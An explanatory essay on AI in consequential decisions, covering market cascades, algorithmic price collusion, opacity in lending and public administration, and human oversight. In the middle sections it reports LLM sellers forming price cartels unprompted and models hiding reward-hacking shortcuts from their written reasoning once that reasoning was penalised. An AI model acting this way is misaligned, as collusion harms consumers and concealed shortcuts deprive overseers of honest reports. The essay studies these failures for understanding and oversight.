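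The baker's loan has almost none of these advantages. If every lender's system started refusing sound bakeries, no exchange could halt the refusals, and nobody would see the shops that never opened. Suspending automated lending would also hurt people waiting for loans. A bank could reverse its decision a year later, but by then the baker might have lost the premises. Pausing automated systems in a hospital or an electricity grid could itself cause an emergency.

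*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional crash of this wider kind in July 2028, in which every AI agent does what its owner wanted. A bug at a large internet company leads its customers' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and turn the customers away. Firms switch to their own machines, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power companies' agents to impose blackouts. Driverless cars then stop in the road and block ambulances.

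The story is not evidence that such a cascade is likely, but it is hard to say who in it could have paused the cascade. Reid and colleagues point out that a company that runs all the agents in a system can stop them all, while on a marketplace shared with other companies it depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

### High prices without an agreement

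A crash at least attracts attention. Pricing algorithms can harm customers for years without any event that would trip a circuit breaker.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both charge a high price. If one cuts its price, it wins customers until the other follows. A rival might take a day to notice the cut, but software can match it within a minute, which leaves little reason to cut. Faster reactions can therefore keep prices high, even though each owner would say that the software makes them more competitive.

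Economists call it tacit collusion when firms jointly keep prices high without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs would learn to do this by themselves. In their simulated market, two programs each sold their own product and chose among 15 prices. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Each remembered only the last price that it and its rival had charged.

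The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a score for every price it could charge after every possible pair of previous prices, 3,375 scores in all. After each round it updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score available next)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their scores.

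Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% was the profit under ordinary competition and 100% was the profit of two firms acting as a single monopoly. The programs reached 70% to 90%. For example, if each firm would earn £100 under competition and £200 under monopoly, each would earn £170 to £190 using the programs. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

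The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. To check that punishment was keeping prices up, the researchers made it ineffective by lowering δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35. The gain fell from over 80% to 16%. It was also small for programs with no memory, which cannot punish.

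At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of learning before their behaviour stabilised, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or 590 days at one a minute. They started raising prices much earlier, but a firm losing money through a long period of random pricing would probably stop using the software.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, remove much of this obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in a similar market and told each one in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a machine. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

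Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected the prices the models set. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices that were too high, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The models' written reasoning also expressed more concern about price wars under the first version. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more.

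A manager could easily write either version without thinking about collusion. Competition law would be hard to apply to the result, because it typically targets explicit agreements between firms, and these firms have no such agreement.

### How far the result carries over

In some experiments, pricing software settles on competitive prices instead of keeping prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. They ran 28 pairings of seven standard learning programs for 10 million rounds each, and 25 ended at competitive prices. Two of the three exceptions involved the same program, which kept prices high when it played against a copy of itself.

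Whether language models kept prices high depended on how researchers set them up. Models that chose a price every round and saw the full record of their rival's prices could keep prices high, but models that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When Bichler and colleagues paired models with different set-ups, one model sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices could stay above cost.

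Differences between real firms may also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, collusion is harder when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient seller has more to gain from cutting its price today. Conversely, many firms may buy the same AI, which could make collusion easier. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model might end up colluding through it.

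Firms are automating their prices. A study cited by Calvano and colleagues found that more than a third of the sellers in a 2015 sample of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had done so. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research that found markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That fits the experiments, but markups could have grown for other reasons, such as firms knowing better what each customer would pay.

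### Markets of AI agents

Other experiments let the agents do more than set a price. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, language models whose only goal was to maximise their total profit took part in a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels, and one proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". Between people, this would be an explicit and illegal agreement. No person had asked the models to collude, although whoever built the market had given the sellers a private way to talk.

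AI agents can also divide up a market without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI-run firms that sold several products came to specialise in different ones, so each firm faced less competition. It also describes research on markets where AI agents shop for customers. Platforms and sellers in these markets separately learned strategies that together exploited the shopping agents' biases, which harmed consumers even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement.

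*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers a simulated market for studying such biases, in which some agents look for a meal on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants. Researchers can test whether the customers' agents favour the first offer they receive, and whether fake credentials or psychological persuasion fool them. If agents did favour the first offer, restaurants would have a reason to compete on response time instead of food.

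All 105 reviewers would be of little use against this kind of harm, because each price can be a sensible response to the rival's last one. The harm is visible only when someone compares the whole market with what competition would have produced. Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately described its intention to cooperate, but a model whose reasoning was a better guide to how it set prices also kept them above the competitive level.

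Regulators could put the burden of compliance on firms. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But to comply, a firm would have to check more than its instructions and choice of model. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, prices also depended on how often an agent revised them and what it could see of its rivals. A manager might well leave those details to whoever installs the software.

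## Decisions whose reasons people cannot check

A lender may be unable to find out why its system refused a loan, even with plenty of reviewers and time. When a baker is refused, for instance, the reviewers can see that she scored 540 and that the bank requires 560, but not why her score was 20 points too low. The remedy depends on why the reason can't be found; for example, publishing a secret formula helps only if somebody can understand it.

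### Secrecy, expertise and mismatch

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people, including those that score credit.

The bank may be keeping its method secret from rivals, or from applicants who might game it. Suppose the method is a simple points card that deducts 20 points for a late payment in the past two years. Once the bank tells the baker this, she can check her records, show that she paid on time and get the loan. If the bank has good reason to keep the card secret, an outside auditor could check it in confidence.

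Or the bank may send her everything, but as thousands of lines of code that she cannot read. She then needs training or, more realistically, an adviser who can read code, because more disclosure will not help her.

The adviser has the same problem when a model computes in a way that does not match how people reason. A machine learning system works out rules from past cases, and the rules that predict best need not resemble how a person would think. Burrell gives an example of a neural network, a program made of many simple connected calculations, that reads handwritten digits. A person recognises an 8 by its two loops, but the network combines the brightness of many pixels without breaking the task into parts such as loops and strokes.

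A lending model might do the same with 2,000 facts about the baker's accounts, where the effect of each fact depends on the others. A late payment might count against a shop but not a farm, and only when cash was low in spring. Even 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, so nobody can list what such a model does in every case. To fix this, the bank would have to replace the model with one that people can follow, which might be less accurate. Otherwise it can only study the model from outside, by changing the facts in an application and seeing how the score changes.

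### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

The baker can at least try another bank. A taxpayer whom an automated system picks out for investigation has no other tax office to go to. The philosopher John Danaher was concerned with public power of this kind when he wrote about "algocracy", his word for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The argument that Danaher (2016) makes in *The Threat of Algocracy* runs roughly as follows:

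1. Public bodies that coerce people need legitimacy, the property that gives them the right to do it.
2. A decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
4. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the results are good.

Anyone who thinks that only results matter will reject the second premise. Danaher answers that, on this view, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that a respectful procedure excuses terrible results, so he counts accuracy as a benefit. An understaffed tax office may catch more evaders with an algorithm, and a carefully built system might be less biased than an official.

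The premise also leaves open how much people need to understand. Danaher's example of partial understanding is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. He thinks public decisions require more understanding than this. Taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick likely evaders, not just know that this is its purpose, although they need not follow every detail.

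The third premise is easier to dispute because it is a forecast. A legislature could, for example, require tax offices to use a points card that fits on one page. Danaher grants that comprehensible systems may be possible in principle, but he expects commercial and government interests to defend secrecy, and machine learning to give better results than simpler methods. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a result may depend on a collection of algorithms that no single person has studied. Even if experts understood the whole collection, everyone else would have to trust them, and Danaher considers rule by experts a threat to legitimacy too.

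*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply from 2025, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards devised for human rulers apply to them with less force. That may be right, but the tax office that bought the system still has duties. If it owes people reasons for investigating them, buying software that cannot provide those reasons does not remove that duty.

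### Trust where nobody can check

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) predicts that institutions will trust AI systems most when they understand them least, and calls this the legitimacy paradox. Institutions delegate partly because a system that optimises a known goal looks more objective than an official with opinions of her own. According to Sahoo, this appeal is strongest in matters too complex for people to verify, where trusting the system is also most dangerous.

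Sahoo asserts the paradox without data, in a paper about hypothetical systems around 2049. But some officials already make a similar argument. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes a passage from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* about public services in Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Administrators and technologists told Eubanks that their new tools increased transparency, because without data there was no way to know what went on in a caseworker's head. She found it deeply troubling to treat people as unknowable and machines as transparent.

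People do not always defer to whatever looks objective. Psychologists in Meehl's time distrusted formulas that they could have checked with a pencil. The paradox is more plausible where mistakes go unnoticed. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, and a run of defaults will damage its trust in the system, but it never finds out whether the baker it refused would have repaid the loan. A system that wrongly refuses thousands of sound businesses can therefore have an excellent record. The bank could test for this by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system turned down, but it would have to accept some bad loans.

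### Asking the model for its reasons

Large language models seem to offer a way around the mismatch because they can give reasons in plain English. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender could read this text to find out why the model refused the baker, if the text describes what actually led to the refusal.

A model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports a test in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. When the models used the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. A lending model could likewise rely on the baker's surname but give a sensible explanation based on cash flow.

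Training can make the problem worse. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

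Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. An overseer who searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. If the signs track real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty led the model to mention them less. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

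A model's written reasoning may be misleading even if developers don't train it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models were trained with a common penalty for drifting far from their earlier behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem.

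Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that monitoring misses some cases and that the opportunity to do it may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were mostly poor at controlling the content of their reasoning when instructed to, which makes deliberate concealment harder. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that developments that make models more capable also tend to make them better at solving problems without writing any reasoning and at controlling the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures, but concludes that models will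 become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

The method improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, a text can predict a decision without giving its cause. Reasoning that lists the baker's weak cash flow and ends in "refuse" predicts the refusal, even if the model refused her because of her surname.

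### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a model's calculations directly, to avoid relying on its own account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers could also change internal steps and check whether the output changed as they predicted, which is much stronger evidence of how the model works than a plausible explanation.

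A bank could use such methods to test for a suspected cause, for example by checking whether the model represents an applicant's ethnicity and whether altering that representation changes the decision. Finding nothing would not rule out the suspected cause, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. The bank also could not expect a full account of every refusal. The Anthropic team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and even in those cases the diagrams simplified what the model did.

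### People's reasons are opaque too

The loan officer may not know why she refused the baker either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

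The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) treats opacity as something people share with machines. Human minds are often opaque to each other, and sometimes to themselves. Demanding real reasons from machines while accepting invented ones from officers would be a double standard.

An auditor can run the baker's application through the system a thousand times, changing only her surname or postcode, and see whether the decision changes. This is one advantage machines have over a loan officer, who would remember the file. It partly supports the position of Eubanks's administrators, but only if the auditor has access to the system.

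Machines compare less favourably with people when the comparison covers institutions as well as minds. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that human institutions have always been opaque, but points out that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and sometimes overturn it. An officer who says that the baker's takings are too low has committed herself to a reason, even if she made it up afterwards. The baker can produce better accounts, and a manager can ask why the officer lent to a café with lower takings. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake at every branch, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only her own files. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) adds that organisations will redesign their work around language models and replace steps that people could once check. An appeal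 may then reach a manager who has only the model's output to judge by.

### Trust without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. By the same reasoning, a patient should prefer an opaque system that finds more cancers to a doctor who finds fewer but explains her decisions well. The Swedish breast-screening trial provides stronger grounds for trusting the procedure it tested than any explanation of a single scan would.

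This reply is weaker for lending, because the bank cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even a well-tested system can stop working when conditions change. People who don't know that the system relies on a supplier's payment pattern won't expect problems when that supplier changes its billing.

Good average results also do little to help a person who is wrongly refused. Suppose careful tests show that 95% of the system's refusals are correct. Out of 1,000 refused applicants, 50 should have had the loan, but the test result doesn't show which 50. The baker needs something specific to her case to show that she is one of them. She can reasonably ask for more than the system's record, even if a bank might reasonably trust the system on that basis.

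### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law gives her some help. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk.

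The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

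The ruling deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise. It also makes the mismatch easier to manage, since a bank can find out what would have changed a decision by rerunning the application with different details, without understanding the model. But there may be many changes that would each have been enough. The baker might have got the loan with £4,000 more in takings, another year of trading or a different postcode. All three explanations can be true, and a bank that chooses which one to send will probably not choose the postcode.

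The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. The Court of Justice had already made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that wants to avoid the duty therefore has to show that the officer's judgement made a difference to the decision.

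## Whether a person who approves a decision still makes it

A loan officer's signature on a refusal is weak evidence that her judgement made a difference. If another officer with different opinions about bakeries would have made the same loans, the decisions come from the AI system. This can happen even when the officer reads every file and believes she is deciding, because much of a decision takes place before anyone signs it.

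### One vacancy and 400 applicants

Suppose the bank needs a new branch manager. Four hundred people apply, and a regional director has to choose one with the help of a hiring system.

The system first selects the applications she will see, rejecting 380 applicants and sending her the other 20. If its criteria for a good manager were unrelated to hers, the person she would have picked from all 400 would reach her only one time in 20. The chance is higher if the criteria partly overlap, but she can find out how much higher only by reading applications that the system rejected.

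The system then ranks the 20 applicants. The director has time for five interviews, so she invites the top five. Nobody is likely to ask her why she followed the ranking. She could invite the applicant in fourteenth place, but if that person did badly in the job, she would have to explain why she ignored the ranking.

To prepare for the interviews, the director reads the system's summary of each application. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how such summaries vary with the candidate's name. In one pair of summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote that one candidate's background suited the "collaborative and innovative environment" of a research job, and that the other's suited its "collaborative and communicative aspects". The first summary scored 0.97 and the second 0.06 on a scale of how much agency the wording gave the candidate. The researchers picked these examples because the gaps were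 large, and the scale turns a modest change of wording into a big difference in score. Still, the director sees only one summary per candidate, so she can't tell what a different name would have changed.

Finally, the system sets the default. After the interviews, the form opens with one candidate already ticked, and the director has to write a reason if she wants someone else. If she is torn between that candidate and another, she will probably accept the default.

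The director signs one appointment and 399 rejections. The system effectively made 395 of those rejections, and it shaped the evidence behind the other four.

Directors relied on assistants and recruitment agencies to screen applicants long before AI, and few people would say those directors had lost control of hiring. Besides reading the last five files closely, the director could write the selection criteria herself and check a sample of the 380 rejected applications. Her wishes would then affect all 400 outcomes. She loses control of the decision when the criteria come from a supplier or from past hiring data and nobody checks who they exclude.

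### How often people defer

Even a director who has all the evidence may go along with a bad recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The director makes an error of omission if she misses a forged reference that the system did not flag, and an error of commission if she appoints the recommended candidate although his application shows that he lacks a required qualification.

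In a hiring experiment reported in *BiasLab* (2026), people who chose candidates without AI picked from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. This shows that a system can change who gets the job even when people make every final choice. *BiasLab* also found that the language models it tested uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, so a chatbot is a poor source of advice on whether to automate recruitment.

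People defer more when disagreeing takes a little extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The director's form adds this kind of effort because it requires a written reason only when she disagrees.

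It is less clear how far these results apply to professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers from Amazon's online marketplace, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks also found automation bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

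The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fits this pattern. AI advice improved participants' performance overall, but automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there were probably too few cases to detect such an effect. When people followed wrong advice under pressure, their errors may have been more severe.

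The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, expertise alone will not protect the bank's borrowers, because a loan officer with ninety seconds per file and a target to meet has much the same incentives as a crowdworker.

### When people improve on the machine

Automation bias is one problem, but people also reject good advice. The baker needs the officer and the system to decide better together than either would alone.

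*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early review of this question. It covered 74 papers, selected from 5,126, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The review expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

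| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

So AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons covered them. Results also varied greatly between experiments.

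One set of experiments in the collection shows the pattern clearly because it used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who are less accurate than the AI cannot tell when it is wrong, so they overrule some of its correct answers as well as some of its mistakes.

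A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *a* of them right. A reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *s* of its right ones. Their accuracy together is:

accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

A person who reviews a machine's decisions improves on the machine only if she corrects more mistakes than the number of good decisions she wrongly overturns. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and overturns a share *s* of its good decisions, then *c* ÷ *s* must be greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

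| Machine's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

When a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes will add more mistakes than she removes if she overrides more than about one in 200 of its correct decisions. Reviewers therefore have to be better as machines become more accurate, although firms usually buy the machines because they outperform the staff. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a reviewer who spoils ten minor decisions may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

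The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tested AI systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern in those experiments still holds, more tasks will fall into the group where a person's involvement lowered accuracy. The trial in which GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases far better than doctors did with its help is an early sign that the pattern might hold.

The design of the experiments may also be part of the problem. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the collection, a person received the AI's input on a case and then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. These showed a small average gain (0.22), which could easily be chance with so few results. The Swedish breast-screening procedure similarly divided the work, and used the AI to set how many radiologists read each scan.

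### Laws that require a person

Legislators have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. The best-known rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

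A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Green quotes guidance from Britain's data protection regulator that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from the article. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a subtler way around the article in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (*Case C‑634/21*). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms,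 but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If the CJEU had accepted that only the lender made a decision, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it had not made a decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU therefore treated the score as the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, whether or not the person affected complains.

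The test in the ruling is who settles the matter in practice, not who signs. By the same reasoning, a supplier's score that almost always determines which applicants a director sees could count as a decision about the 380 she never sees. But the result depends on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. Lenders therefore have a reason to record how often their officers depart from the score.

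Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. High-risk uses include many decisions about hiring and consumer credit.

The article does not yet apply to these uses. An amendment moved its starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards and guidelines before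 they had to comply.

### Green's objection

Green thinks that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He found two flaws in these policies.

He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often override algorithms, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not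 remove it.

The other flaw, which follows from this, is that requiring a person makes a bad system look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool that it would not dare to use without one. The rule also gives the agency someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, who had not chosen to buy it. The police chief also blamed the officers, saying that the investigation had failed and not the software, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

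Green finds the same problem in court reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

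How often people disagree with a system is a poor measure of rubber-stamping, though some guidance uses it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A careful officer who overrides exactly those 20 and a careless one who overrides 20 at random both disagree 2% of the time, but the careless officer corrects, on average, less than one mistake and spoils more than 19 good decisions. A bank could tell them apart by planting files with known mistakes and counting how many each officer finds.

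One reply to Green is that he is too pessimistic about what people can do. The 2025 survey found little or no automation bias among experts on realistic tasks, and people greatly improved on the AI at identifying birds. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design may help, for example by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reaches a more hopeful result than older studies of explanations. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

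Lawyers can argue that the rules have improved since Green wrote, because the SCHUFA ruling makes it riskier to present an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it. But the ruling only helps to identify such decisions, and does not make people better at reviewing them.

A third reply is that, accuracy aside, someone who loses a job or a benefit may want a person to hear their side, as Weizenbaum would have expected. That is a good reason to hold a hearing, but a reviewer who spends ninety seconds on a file and never meets the person affected is not giving them a hearing.

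Green wants government agencies to justify each system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to wait until the public has reviewed and approved the justification. The agency would then bear the burden of proof, rather than the officer at the end of the process. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions or ban all government algorithms. His evidence supports his proposal better than it supports a general claim that people cannot oversee machines.

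### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes the human check. The scheme compared benefit recipients' declared earnings with tax records and used an average where information was missing. It did not use machine learning. The public inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as a rigid system of business rules.

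The tax office had recorded people's yearly incomes, but the law calculated benefits from what they earned each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights, then had no work for the other 16 and claimed benefits. Her yearly income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had earned A$500 in each of the 16 fortnights for which she had truthfully reported nothing, giving a total of A$8,000 in undeclared income that didn't exist.

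Officials had known about this problem. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, explains that before the scheme, a compliance officer handled every investigation. The officer asked for payslips and, if they did not settle the matter, usually wrote to the employer for payroll records. Guidelines allowed averaging only after every other way of finding the real figures had failed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find and enter the records themselves, sometimes from years earlier. If they did not, the system averaged their income.

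The change saved a lot of labour. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that officers had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that 526,000 people received debt notices and that the illegal debts contributed to the suicides of two young men. It quotes the inquiry's finding that removing human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did".

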